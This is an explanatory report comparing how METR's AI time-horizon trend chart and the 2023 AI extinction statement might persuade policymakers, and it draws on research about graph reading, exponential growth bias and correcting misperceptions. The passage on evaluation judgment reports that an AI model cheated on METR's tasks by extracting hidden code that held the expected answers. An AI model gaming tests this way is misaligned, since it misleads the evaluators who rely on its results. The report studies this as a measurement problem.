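# Trend Charts and Expert Warnings: Which Persuades Policymakers About AI

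## Trend charts and expert warnings as evidence for officials

Policymakers (elected politicians, their staff, and the officials who draft or carry out policy) learn about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) partly from trend charts and expert warnings. A trend chart is a graph of one measured quantity over time, used to support a claim about where it is heading. In an expert warning, people with recognised knowledge of a subject say that a harm is possible or likely, based on their judgment rather than on a displayed measurement.

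One widely shared trend chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR introduced the chart on 19 March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It plots the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete against the models' release dates. That length had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR concluded that, if the trend held, AI systems would within five years handle a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

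The best-known expert warning is a 22-word sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The sentence contains no figures, dates or explanation of how extinction would happen.

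### What a reader has to trust

Someone who accepts METR's conclusion trusts both a measurement and an extrapolation from it. METR put its analysis code and data online, so an official who doubts the measurement can ask a statistician to check it. Nobody can check the extrapolation until the years in question arrive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the chart, extended the line to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, and reached a central estimate of mid-2029. Its 80% interval was only about two years wide, but it left out any future change in the trend and the chance that progress on test tasks does not carry over to real work. The researchers wrote that these two factors account for most of their uncertainty.

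An expert warning gives the reader no data to reanalyze. To accept it, the reader has to trust that the experts know the subject, that they are candid, and that understanding how AI systems work qualifies them to predict how those systems will affect society. The reader can check who signed, how many signed, whether they agree with one another and what they stand to gain. The press release therefore mostly lists credentials: authors of the standard textbooks, three Turing Award winners, and the two most cited computer scientists. It also names the inventor of a technique for internet telephony and a former president of Estonia, who are both eminent, but in areas not closely related to extinction risk.

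### How METR measures a time horizon

The vertical axis of METR's chart shows the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, explained the reason for this measure in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of problems. Models do badly on it at first, later ones do well, and after a few years the problems are too easy to show differences between models. Researchers who wanted to describe a decade of progress therefore had to compare different benchmarks intuitively. Human working time gave them a common scale.

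Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, nearly all of them from software work. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Ninety-seven were tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, such as converting a data file from one format to another, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes. The remaining seven were machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

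METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person has little effect on. The timings came from more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to rely on their own estimates.

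Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results as success or failure. Models succeed at nearly all the short tasks and fail at most of the long ones. When METR launched the chart, the current models managed almost every task that took people less than four minutes and fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours. Through each model's results the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, of this form:

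probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. The odds are even on a task exactly as long as the horizon, which is a 50% chance of success. If β is 1, the odds are two to one on a task half as long as the horizon and four to one, or an 80% chance, on a task a quarter as long. Real models are close to this or somewhat worse, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons.

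The last step is to plot each model's 50% horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimate the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long, or nearly twelve doublings in about six years. Rein's interviewer cited 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR added to the chart in December 2025. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, gave 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, but cautioned that this figure was noisy. METR enlarged its set of tasks over this period, so the later values are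 not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. It also ran short of hard tasks, and since May 2026 it has warned on the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set.

METR is more confident in the slope than in any single point. If the chosen tasks are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the line shifts upwards but keeps the same slope. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would move a forecast date by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings and each takes seven months.

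The figure is easy to misread. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also assume someone new to the project, like a freelancer, and a person who already knows the code would often be quicker.

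Equal steps up the axis may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on the chart. An official who looks only at the trend line can't see this difference.

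The points on a trend chart also depend partly on human judgment. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that held the expected answer. Its horizon therefore depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated such attempts. Readers of a trend chart still have to trust people, but only on particular decisions, which the chart's makers can write down and others can dispute.

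### Four meanings of "persuade"

Persuading a policymaker can mean at least four things. A chart or warning may get attention, as when a minister reads the briefing or a committee puts the subject on its agenda. It may change a factual belief, such as how fast AI capabilities are growing. It may raise support for a policy, such as a rule that companies must test their models before release. Or it may lead to action, which means a vote or an amendment for a legislator and a drafted rule or a budget line for a civil servant.

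The organisers of the 2023 statement mainly wanted to draw attention to the risk. Their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might "open up discussion". *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement from the same day, expressed hope of bringing the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can voice in public without seeming extreme. Neither text names a law that the signatories wanted, so it would be odd to call the statement a failure because no particular law followed.

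METR's chart has won attention too. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an engineer at Google DeepMind described the benchmark as "many people's first introduction" to the argument that AI will matter a great deal. The chart's more direct use, though, is to change factual beliefs, because it gives readers a number to compare with their own guesses. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR employee revised such beliefs, judging software engineering forecasts made only a month earlier "much too conservative". But this one employee already worked on the subject and cared about it, so the example is not evidence of what a legislator would do with the same information.

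A study of any one of these outcomes is no evidence about the other three. For example, a finding that graphs correct people's factual errors doesn't show that graphs change policy preferences, agendas or votes. Two legislators can both come to believe that time horizons double every seven months, yet one may want to slow AI companies down while the other wants to help them build faster to beat a rival country. A warning may put AI on a committee's agenda without changing any member's factual beliefs. A member may also vote for an AI bill because the party leadership asked for it, with no change of belief. Researchers have a practical reason to blur these distinctions, because they can measure belief with a ten-minute questionnaire, whereas a vote comes months later and has many causes.

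### Why a fair comparison is hard

Suppose a researcher showed METR's chart to one group of legislators and the extinction statement to another, and the chart proved more persuasive. It would be hard to tell whether format, content or source was responsible. The chart is a graph about the length of software tasks, and it comes from a small research organisation. The statement is a sentence about human extinction, and its signatories include some of the most famous people in the field.

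A fair test changes one of the three and holds the other two fixed. To isolate format, the researcher would show some legislators the chart and others a sentence with the same figures, both under METR's name. To isolate source, the researcher would show all the legislators the same chart, but under METR's name for some and perhaps an AI company's for others.

Content is hard to keep the same across groups, because replacing a measurement with a judgment tends to change the claim itself. METR's chart shows no harms, and the statement gives no growth rate. A researcher would need a claim that both kinds of evidence can support, such as a date by which AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks. One group would read that the measured trend reaches that point in mid-2029, and the other would read that experts, using their own judgment, expect it then. The same organisation would report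 both.

Even then, the effects of format, content and source might not simply add up. A graph might help a little-known organisation, which has to show its evidence, but do nothing for a Turing Award winner. Testing this would take eight versions, one for each combination of two formats, two kinds of content and two sources. A parliament of 600 members would supply at most 75 people per version, and fewer because not everyone would take part. A simpler test of the chart against the statement could help a campaigner choose between those two documents, but it could not support a general claim about charts and warnings.

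Outside experiments, policymakers often see trend charts and expert warnings together. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the chart and then warns that no government is prepared for what the curve implies. An official who is worried after reading it may have responded to either the chart or the warning.

Expert warnings can themselves rest on a measurement. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, and on 5 November they reported that the company was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) pointed out that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked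 out. Should they be?* (2026) called the report the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarmed statements by AI safety researchers that month. Officials who read those statements had little more than METR's word for the measurement behind them.

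## How people read a steeply rising curve

Officials, like other readers, take in a trend chart roughly in stages. Almost at once, and without effort, they see that the line rises and bends upwards. They may then look at the title, the labels and the numbers on the axes, and correct that first impression. Finally they draw a conclusion, for example that AI will soon be able to do a week's work. People often move back and forth between these stages, and a hurried reader may never get to the labels. The first impression also tends to last, and people who recall a graph later rely more on that impression than on the figures.

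### What the eye judges well and badly

Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, divided the first stage into ten simple visual judgments and ranked them by how accurately people make them. From most to least accurate, the order is:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along matching scales that are not aligned, as in separate panels
3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
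6. shading and colour saturation

They offered this order as a hypothesis and tested only parts of it. *An experiment in graphical perception* later compared six of the judgments and found a similar order, with position first, length second, angle and slope third, and area last.

Readers of METR's chart find a model's time horizon by judging the position of a point, which people do well. They judge how fast horizons are growing from the slope, which people read less accurately. To notice that growth is speeding up, they have to judge curvature, which is among the things people judge least accurately. An official will therefore probably get a better idea of how capable the newest model is than of how fast capability is rising, although the slope is more reliable than the estimate for a single model.

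Cleveland and McGill agreed that a table would be better if only exact numbers mattered, but they did not conclude that graphs are a poor way to show growth. The advantage of a graph is that people can see a pattern in it. When Cleveland and McGill redrew a curved set of points as pairs of bars, the bend was hard to see even though the numbers were the same.

The ranking may not hold for every use of a graph. When McColeman, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked people to redraw a chart they had just seen, length and angle did better than position in some versions of the task. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, people spotted differences in area most often, even though they judged the size of those differences poorly. A designer trying to catch a minister's eye may therefore choose a form that the minister misreads.

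Graph literacy is the ability to get information from graphs, and researchers distinguish three levels. The simplest is reading a value, such as one model's time horizon. Comparing values is harder, such as working out how many times longer one horizon is than another. The hardest is estimating something the graph doesn't show, such as the horizon in 2029, which is what readers of METR's chart have to do. Practice and schooling improve all of these skills, but people who are well educated or good with numbers are not always good at reading graphs.

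### Why people underestimate doubling

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant factor. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people a pollution index for 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asking for its value in 1979. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half of the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

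*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) modeled the error by assuming that people multiply by a constant factor but typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. With exactly a fifth, the yearly factor of 2.7 becomes 1.2, and the forecast for 1979 is about 400. A longer run of data did not help. The error occurs with graphs as well as lists of numbers, though *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that it was much smaller when the series fell instead of rising.

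People have much less trouble with straight lines. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight trends precisely and with little bias.

A low forecast is a mistake only if the person accepts that the growth will continue and still miscalculates the result. Many things that grow exponentially later level off, and a person who expects this may be reasoning well.

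In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) examined the bias toward seeing exponential growth as linear. They ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US COVID-19 cases were rising very fast. In the first, participants guessed the total number of cases on each day from 17 to 21 March. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives showed the bias more strongly than liberals.

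In the second study, half the participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely than the other participants' did, and they were more supportive of social distancing. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them worked towards the answer in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's, and they too were more supportive of distancing. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from working through the doublings one at a time.

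The participants worked with numbers, not graphs, so these results show how people think about doubling in general. Earlier attempts to correct the bias by instruction had mostly failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that constant news of the virus made people more ready to understand. If so, the same instruction may work less well for AI, since few officials have followed time horizons as closely as the public followed case numbers.

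### A worked example

When a time horizon doubles at a constant pace, its future length is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Here H0 is the starting horizon, t is the time elapsed, and d is the doubling time. If a one-hour horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years and reaches 2^6, or 64 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times and reaches about 11 hours. A reader who sees the horizon go from one hour to two in the first four months and extends that gain in a straight line, adding an hour every four months, would expect seven hours after two years.

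| Months from start | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Adding 1 hour every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 20 | 32 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 24 | 64 | 10.8 | 7 |

If the true doubling time is four months, the straight-line forecast is right at four months and only an hour short at eight, but by two years it is too low by a factor of nine. An official who checks the forecast early will therefore see little reason to drop it.

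People who understand exponential growth can still disagree about which doubling time to use. The long-run doubling time on METR's chart is seven months, but *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* puts it at around 3.5 months since 2024. If one official assumed seven months and another assumed four, their forecasts for two years out would differ about sixfold.

People's estimates also depend on how the growth rate is worded. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) described an outbreak of 974 cases to 459 students at Swiss universities and asked them to estimate, without a calculator, how many cases there would be after 30 days. Some students read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and others read the same rate as a doubling every three days. The correct answer was about a million. Of the students given the daily percentage,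 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. Of those given the doubling time, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000.

Other students estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases. The median answer was correct, at 30 days, however the growth was described. Only 21% of those given the doubling time thought it would take longer. METR already uses the wording that worked best here, since it gives a doubling time and a date by which AI systems will be able to do month-long tasks.

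Schonger and Sele also asked students how many cases the country would avoid in 30 days if health measures slowed the spread so that cases doubled every eight days instead of every three. The median guess was 82,000, but the correct answer is about 984,000. Other students estimated how much time the measures would gain before the millionth case, and their median answer of 50 days was correct. An official weighing a policy to slow the growth of AI capabilities might also underestimate its benefit, and might judge the policy more accurately if its effect were given in months.

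### Linear and logarithmic axes

If METR's chart were printed 12 centimetres tall, with the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, each hour would take up one centimetre on a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts. OpenAI's o3, at 110 minutes, would sit 1.8 centimetres up, and GPT-2, at 2 seconds, would be less than a hundredth of a millimetre above zero. On a logarithmic axis starting at GPT-2, each doubling would take up about 8 millimetres, and o3 would sit nearly 10 centimetres up.

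The linear version shows how many hours each new model adds. But it makes the early years look as if there was no progress at all, and growth seems to take off suddenly near the right-hand edge. The axis creates this apparent take-off. A steady exponential curve has the same shape wherever the chart stops, so a chart that ended at o3 would seem to take off just before o3.

On a logarithmic axis, any change in the pace of growth appears as a bend in the straight line. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* switches to a logarithmic axis to make the faster growth since 2024 easier to see. But the axis also hides the size of the gains. The step from 6 hours to 12 is the same height as the step from 2 seconds to 4, so a reader who ignores the labels may see only modest, regular progress.

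In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a chart of US deaths from COVID-19 up to 18 April 2020. Half saw it with a linear axis and half with a logarithmic one. The researchers asked whether deaths had risen more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. Their regression results imply that 84% of the linear group answered correctly, against 41% of the logarithmic group. For a similar question about an invented infection, the figures were 92% and 10%.

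A score of 10% is too low to come from guessing between two periods. Most of the logarithmic group probably took the steeper stretch of line to mean more deaths, when it meant a larger percentage rise. The group also did worse at predicting the total a week later, and tended to guess too high. Romano and colleagues concluded that the media and policymakers should use linear axes by default when they address the public.

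Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, came to the opposite conclusion about prediction. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. With a logarithmic axis, the estimates were about right for the slowest-growing virus and, for the next slowest, more accurate than with a linear axis. The estimates were worst for the fastest-growing viruses on a linear axis that ran up to 10,000 cases, which squashed the early growth into the bottom of the graph.

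Two differences probably explain the conflict. Hutzler and colleagues taught their volunteers how logarithmic axes work, but Romano and colleagues did not. The invented viruses in Hutzler's study also kept growing by at least 22% a day, whereas US deaths rose by only 39% in the whole week that Romano's participants had to predict. Extending a curve on a linear axis by eye produces much smaller errors when growth has already slowed. METR's trend has not slowed in this way, which favours the logarithmic axis, but an official who sees the chart in a news story won't have been taught how to read it. Showing both versions, with a sentence on how to read each, would avoid the choice.

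The evidence that the axis changes policy preferences is weaker. Romano and colleagues report that the linear group wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed about 15 to 17 days longer, but supported the closures less strongly. Both differences are statistically significant only after the researchers adjust for other answers, including how worried people were and how well they understood the graph. People gave those answers after seeing the graph, which may have influenced them, so adjusting for them can produce a misleading difference. Without the adjustment, the two randomly chosen groups do not differ significantly on any of the policy questions.

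Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, also found no effect. In early April 2020 they showed 2,500 Canadians a linear graph of cases, a logarithmic graph or no graph. The three groups supported the stay-at-home order about equally and expected similar waits before going back to work. But 54% of respondents gave the order the highest possible score, which left little room for a graph to raise support. Most had also probably seen many such graphs already.

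Nearly all of these participants were students or members of the public. Officials may read graphs better because they see more of them. However, Hutzler and colleagues cite Wagenaar and Sagaria's work as evidence that political decision-makers also underestimate exponential growth, and Romano and colleagues cite studies in which even experts had trouble with logarithmic axes. Fischer and colleagues (2020) tested graphs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on decision-makers from governments and other organisations, and concluded that such graphs can improve or bias understanding.

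None of these experiments used an AI trend chart. Readers of an epidemic curve at least know what a death or a case is, but an official reading METR's chart could judge the slope correctly and still misunderstand what a time horizon is.

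## Whether graphs correct false beliefs better than text

A misperception is a factual belief that is false or unsupported by the best available evidence. Some people hold a misperception because they have never seen the correct figures, and a good graph could fix that. Others have seen the figures and dislike them. They may engage in motivated reasoning, judging evidence by whether it suits what they already believe or want, in which case a clearer presentation may not help.

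In *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*, Nyhan and Reifler (2017) tested whether a lack of information and threats to identity help explain false beliefs. In each of three experiments with Americans, they randomly assigned some participants to see a graph that contradicted a common misperception. They also randomly assigned some to write about a time when a value they cared about, such as creativity, had made them feel good about themselves. Psychologists call this self-affirmation, and in theory people who feel secure find it easier to admit an uncomfortable fact. Those not assigned this exercise listed what they had recently eaten and drunk.

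### Attacks in Iraq and jobs under Obama

In early 2007 the US began sending 30,000 more troops to Iraq, a move called the surge. Insurgent attacks then fell sharply. In October 2008 Nyhan and Reifler surveyed an online sample of 1,000 people designed to resemble the general population. Everyone read about the troop increase, and about half also saw a graph of weekly attacks since January 2004.

People who wanted US troops out of Iraq had the most reason to resist the news that attacks had fallen. Among those who had not done the self-affirmation exercise, 56% of people who saw no graph said attacks had risen or stayed the same, compared with 33% of people who saw the graph. Most opponents of withdrawal already knew that attacks had fallen, so the graph had few false beliefs to correct. The percentages from this paper are predictions from a statistical model that adjusts for characteristics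 such as sex and education.

By February 2011 a Democrat was president, so good economic news was now unwelcome to his opponents. Nyhan and Reifler recruited 472 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. About half saw a graph showing that the number of jobs in the United States had risen from 129.3 million to 130.3 million in a year. The graph made answers more accurate in every group, including people who disapproved of Barack Obama's handling of the economy. However, the researchers counted "stayed about the same" as a misperception, even though the rise was less than 1% and that answer was not far wrong.

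Self-affirmation gave less consistent results. Among supporters of withdrawal who saw no graph, it lowered the share with the misperception from 56% to 40%. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that some people already partly know the right answer but are uncomfortable giving it. The exercise did not make people more receptive to the graph in either experiment, although Nyhan and Reifler had expected it to, based on earlier research.

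These two experiments can't show that a graph works better than text, because the people who saw no graph got no numbers either. A sentence with the same numbers might have worked just as well.

### Global temperature

Nyhan and Reifler's third experiment compared a graph with text directly. In July and August 2011 they recruited 359 people from an online panel who had earlier identified as Republicans, the group most likely to hold false beliefs about global warming. Some saw a line graph of average global surface temperature since 1940, based on four sets of records. Others read a paragraph about the same records. It stated that temperatures had risen by about 0.5°C over three decades and that the last decade was the warmest since 1940. The rest saw neither the graph nor the paragraph.

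All participants then answered two questions. One was whether temperatures had gone up, stayed about the same or gone down in the last thirty years. The other was whether global warming was a proven fact caused mostly by emissions, a proven fact caused mostly by nature, or a theory "not yet proven". The table gives the results for participants who did not do the self-affirmation exercise.

| Belief | Republicans | No information | Graph |
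|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures fell or stayed the same | Weaker | 49% | 10% |
| Temperatures fell or stayed the same | Strong | 35% | 12% |
| Global warming is an unproven theory | Weaker | 65% | 41% |
| Global warming is an unproven theory | Strong | 50% | 48% |

The paragraph had no significant effect on answers to the temperature question. The graph did significantly better among both weaker and strong Republicans. Participants spent about the same amount of time on each, so the graph's advantage did not come from holding their attention longer.

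The results were different for the broader question. The graph changed the answers of weaker Republicans but had no measurable effect on strong ones, and it did not do measurably better than the paragraph in either group. Among weaker Republicans, the paragraph's estimated effect was about two-thirds as large as the graph's. In a sample of this size, that was too small to distinguish from no effect, but too close to the graph's effect to show that the graph was better.

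The graph therefore corrected people's beliefs about the fact it displayed, but did not reliably change the conclusion they drew from that fact. This can be rational, since a person can accept that the world has warmed and still doubt the theory about why. Fansher and colleagues (2025) point out that graphs of climate data can show temperatures rising alongside carbon emissions but not the greenhouse effect that connects them. METR's chart could likewise correct an official's guess about how fast time horizons have grown without settling whether that growth is dangerous.

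The graph and the paragraph also differed in content. The graph showed seventy years of data, while much of the paragraph described who collected the records and how closely they agreed. Half a degree also sounds small, so some readers may have believed the paragraph and still thought "about the same" was a fair description. The graph plotted differences from a baseline, so half a degree could take up much of its height and look like a large change, which may explain part of the graph's advantage. A longer paragraph, or one that explained why half a degree matters, might have narrowed the gap.

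The sample was also small. The study had six versions, covering three kinds of information with or without self-affirmation, and each version had between 50 and 68 participants. Splitting them by strength of party loyalty left roughly 30 in each comparison. A fall from 49% to 10% is too large to attribute to chance, but its true size could be quite different. The data are fifteen years old and come from one graph, one paragraph and one party. Nyhan and Reifler did not test whether the effect lasted.

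Text can correct false beliefs in other settings. In a later review, *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan concluded that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, whether they come as articles, labels or graphics. For example, people who learn of the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change become more likely to accept it. The effects are smaller for real political issues, and published results may overstate them because journals prefer positive findings.

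The graph had a large effect only on the temperature question. Compared with no information, it raised the share of weaker Republicans who answered correctly from 51% to 90%. People who repeat this finding tend to broaden it. The blog *chaos of data*, reporting a talk by the journalist John Burn-Murdoch, describes Republicans as three to four times more likely to "accept climate science" after seeing a chart instead of a paragraph. That multiple is misleading because it describes the fall in wrong answers, while the share of correct answers less than doubled.

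### Charts and existing opinions

In 2014, Anshul Pandey and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether charts change opinions. According to Fratamico's (2014) slides about the study, *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization*, 720 US residents took part through Mechanical Turk. They rated their agreement with a claim, read evidence for it with the data in either charts or tables, and rated their agreement again. The three claims were that violent video games do not contribute to youth violence, that lowering corporate income tax creates jobs, and that imprisonment does not reduce crime.

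Several of the same researchers summarised the results in Rall, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2016), *Data Visualization for Human Rights Advocacy*. Charts were more persuasive than tables for people who began without a strong opinion, but tables seemed to work better for people who began strongly opposed to the claim. The evidence for the second result is weaker because fewer people began strongly opposed, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of the three claims individually, though it was significant when the researchers combined all three.

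In the temperature experiment, by contrast, a graph worked even on strong Republicans. Nyhan and Reifler asked a question that people could answer by looking at the line, whereas Pandey and colleagues asked about cause and effect, which their data could not settle. For example, their evidence included the fact that video game sales quadrupled between 1995 and 2008 while juvenile crime fell. A sceptic can accept both trends and still believe that games make some children violent. Charts seem to lose their advantage with opponents when the question is how to interpret the data rather than what the data show.

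Pandey and colleagues also compared charts with tables, not with prose, and could not tell whether the charts worked because they conveyed more information or because of how they looked. Tables can be better for careful reasoning. Xiong and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw data in a table were more likely to compare ratios, which more often led them to the right answer.

### Do charts persuade just by looking scientific?

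Aner Tal and Brian Wansink argued in 2014 that even a trivial graph persuades people because it looks like science. If they were right, officials would have reason to distrust their own reaction to any chart. Their participants read that a new drug had reduced the share of people who got a cold from 87% to 47%. Some also saw a bar chart of those two numbers, which added no information. Ten of the 31 people who didn't see the chart said the drug didn't really reduce illness, compared with 1 of the 29 who did see it.

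In another experiment, with 56 participants, Tal and Wansink gave the group without a chart an extra sentence repeating the numbers, but the chart still made people more confident in the drug. When asked about half an hour later to recall the size of the reduction, the two groups did about equally well. Tal and Wansink concluded that the chart had not improved understanding and must have persuaded people in some other way.

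In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts* (2018), Dragicevic and Jansen doubted that conclusion, because people can remember the number 20 without understanding how well a drug works, and because the test was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit from the chart. They repeated the experiments four times with 623 people in total and added a better test of understanding. Participants had to imagine 20 people who would otherwise catch a cold and estimate how many would still catch it after taking the drug. With the first set of figures, the answer is about 11, because 47 is 54% of 87.

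The persuasive effect did not reappear. In the first replication, 90% of people without the chart and 87% of people with it said that the drug reduced illness. In the fourth, which included only US residents, the chart made people less convinced. Dragicevic and Jansen tentatively suggest that the label "Control" on one bar may have reminded readers that the numbers came from a clinical trial and should be read with caution. Across all four experiments, the chart probably improved understanding slightly and very likely reduced persuasion.

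The chart clearly improved understanding only in the first replication, where the text spelled out its numbers in words. The average error there was about a third smaller with the chart. When the text also gave the numbers as numerals, the difference could have been due to chance.

The *Blinded with science* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists no other attempt to repeat Tal and Wansink's work. Four larger experiments are better evidence than two small ones, so there is little reason to believe that a plain chart persuades just by looking scientific. But the charts in dispute had two bars that repeated two numbers, whereas a trend chart also shows a pattern.

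Researchers at Georgia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, found that people drew different conclusions from the same chart when its annotations differed. Some of a graph's apparent effect may therefore come from its caption.

### Stories, statistics and memory

A trend chart summarises many cases, and in public debate it usually competes with a story about a single case. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Traci Freling and colleagues, found that statistics tended to be more persuasive when people had little emotional involvement in the subject, but stories tended to be more persuasive when involvement was high, for instance when the threat was severe or concerned people's own health.

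Stories also affect beliefs for longer than statistics do. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann measured people's beliefs immediately after they received information and again a day later. Over that day, the effect of statistics on beliefs faded by 73%, and the effect of stories by 32%. Questionnaires that people fill in immediately, as in Nyhan and Reifler's experiments, may therefore overstate how well charts correct beliefs. These studies compared statistics with stories, not graphs with text, and people may still remember a striking line on a graph better than a number in a sentence.

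Adding a story to a chart can make the chart seem less neutral. *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text* (2026) examined charts about gun violence with text about either a specific event or the general problem. Readers whose negative feelings increased more also became more supportive of gun control, but a single viewing did little to change attitudes overall. Readers thought the version about a specific event favoured gun control more strongly, although the data were the same. An organisation that depends on a reputation for neutrality might lose some of it by putting a vivid case beside its chart.

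The effect of even a decisive correction can wear off. Nyhan's review gives the example of Obama's full birth certificate, released in April 2011 to answer the false claim that he was born abroad. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose immediately but was back at its earlier level by 2012. Politicians and media outlets that people trust often keep repeating a false claim long after it is corrected, while most people see the correction once, if at all. Even when factual beliefs improve, opinions about policy often don't change, because people reinterpret the facts to fit their views, such as by blaming someone else for those facts.

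Studies have established fairly well that a clear graph can correct the public's beliefs about the trend it shows, at least for a few minutes and even when the news is unwelcome. The evidence that graphs do this better than text comes mainly from one experiment with 359 Republicans. There is much less evidence that graphs change what people want governments to do. Almost all the participants were online volunteers with no decision to make. Officials may respond differently because they have advisers and positions to defend.

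## How politicians and officials respond to data, stories and expert advice in experiments

Politicians and officials seldom take part in experiments, and no published experiment appears to have shown them an AI trend chart or a warning like the 2023 extinction statement. The closest experiment tested which emails about AI get a response from legislators.

### Emails about AI to state legislators

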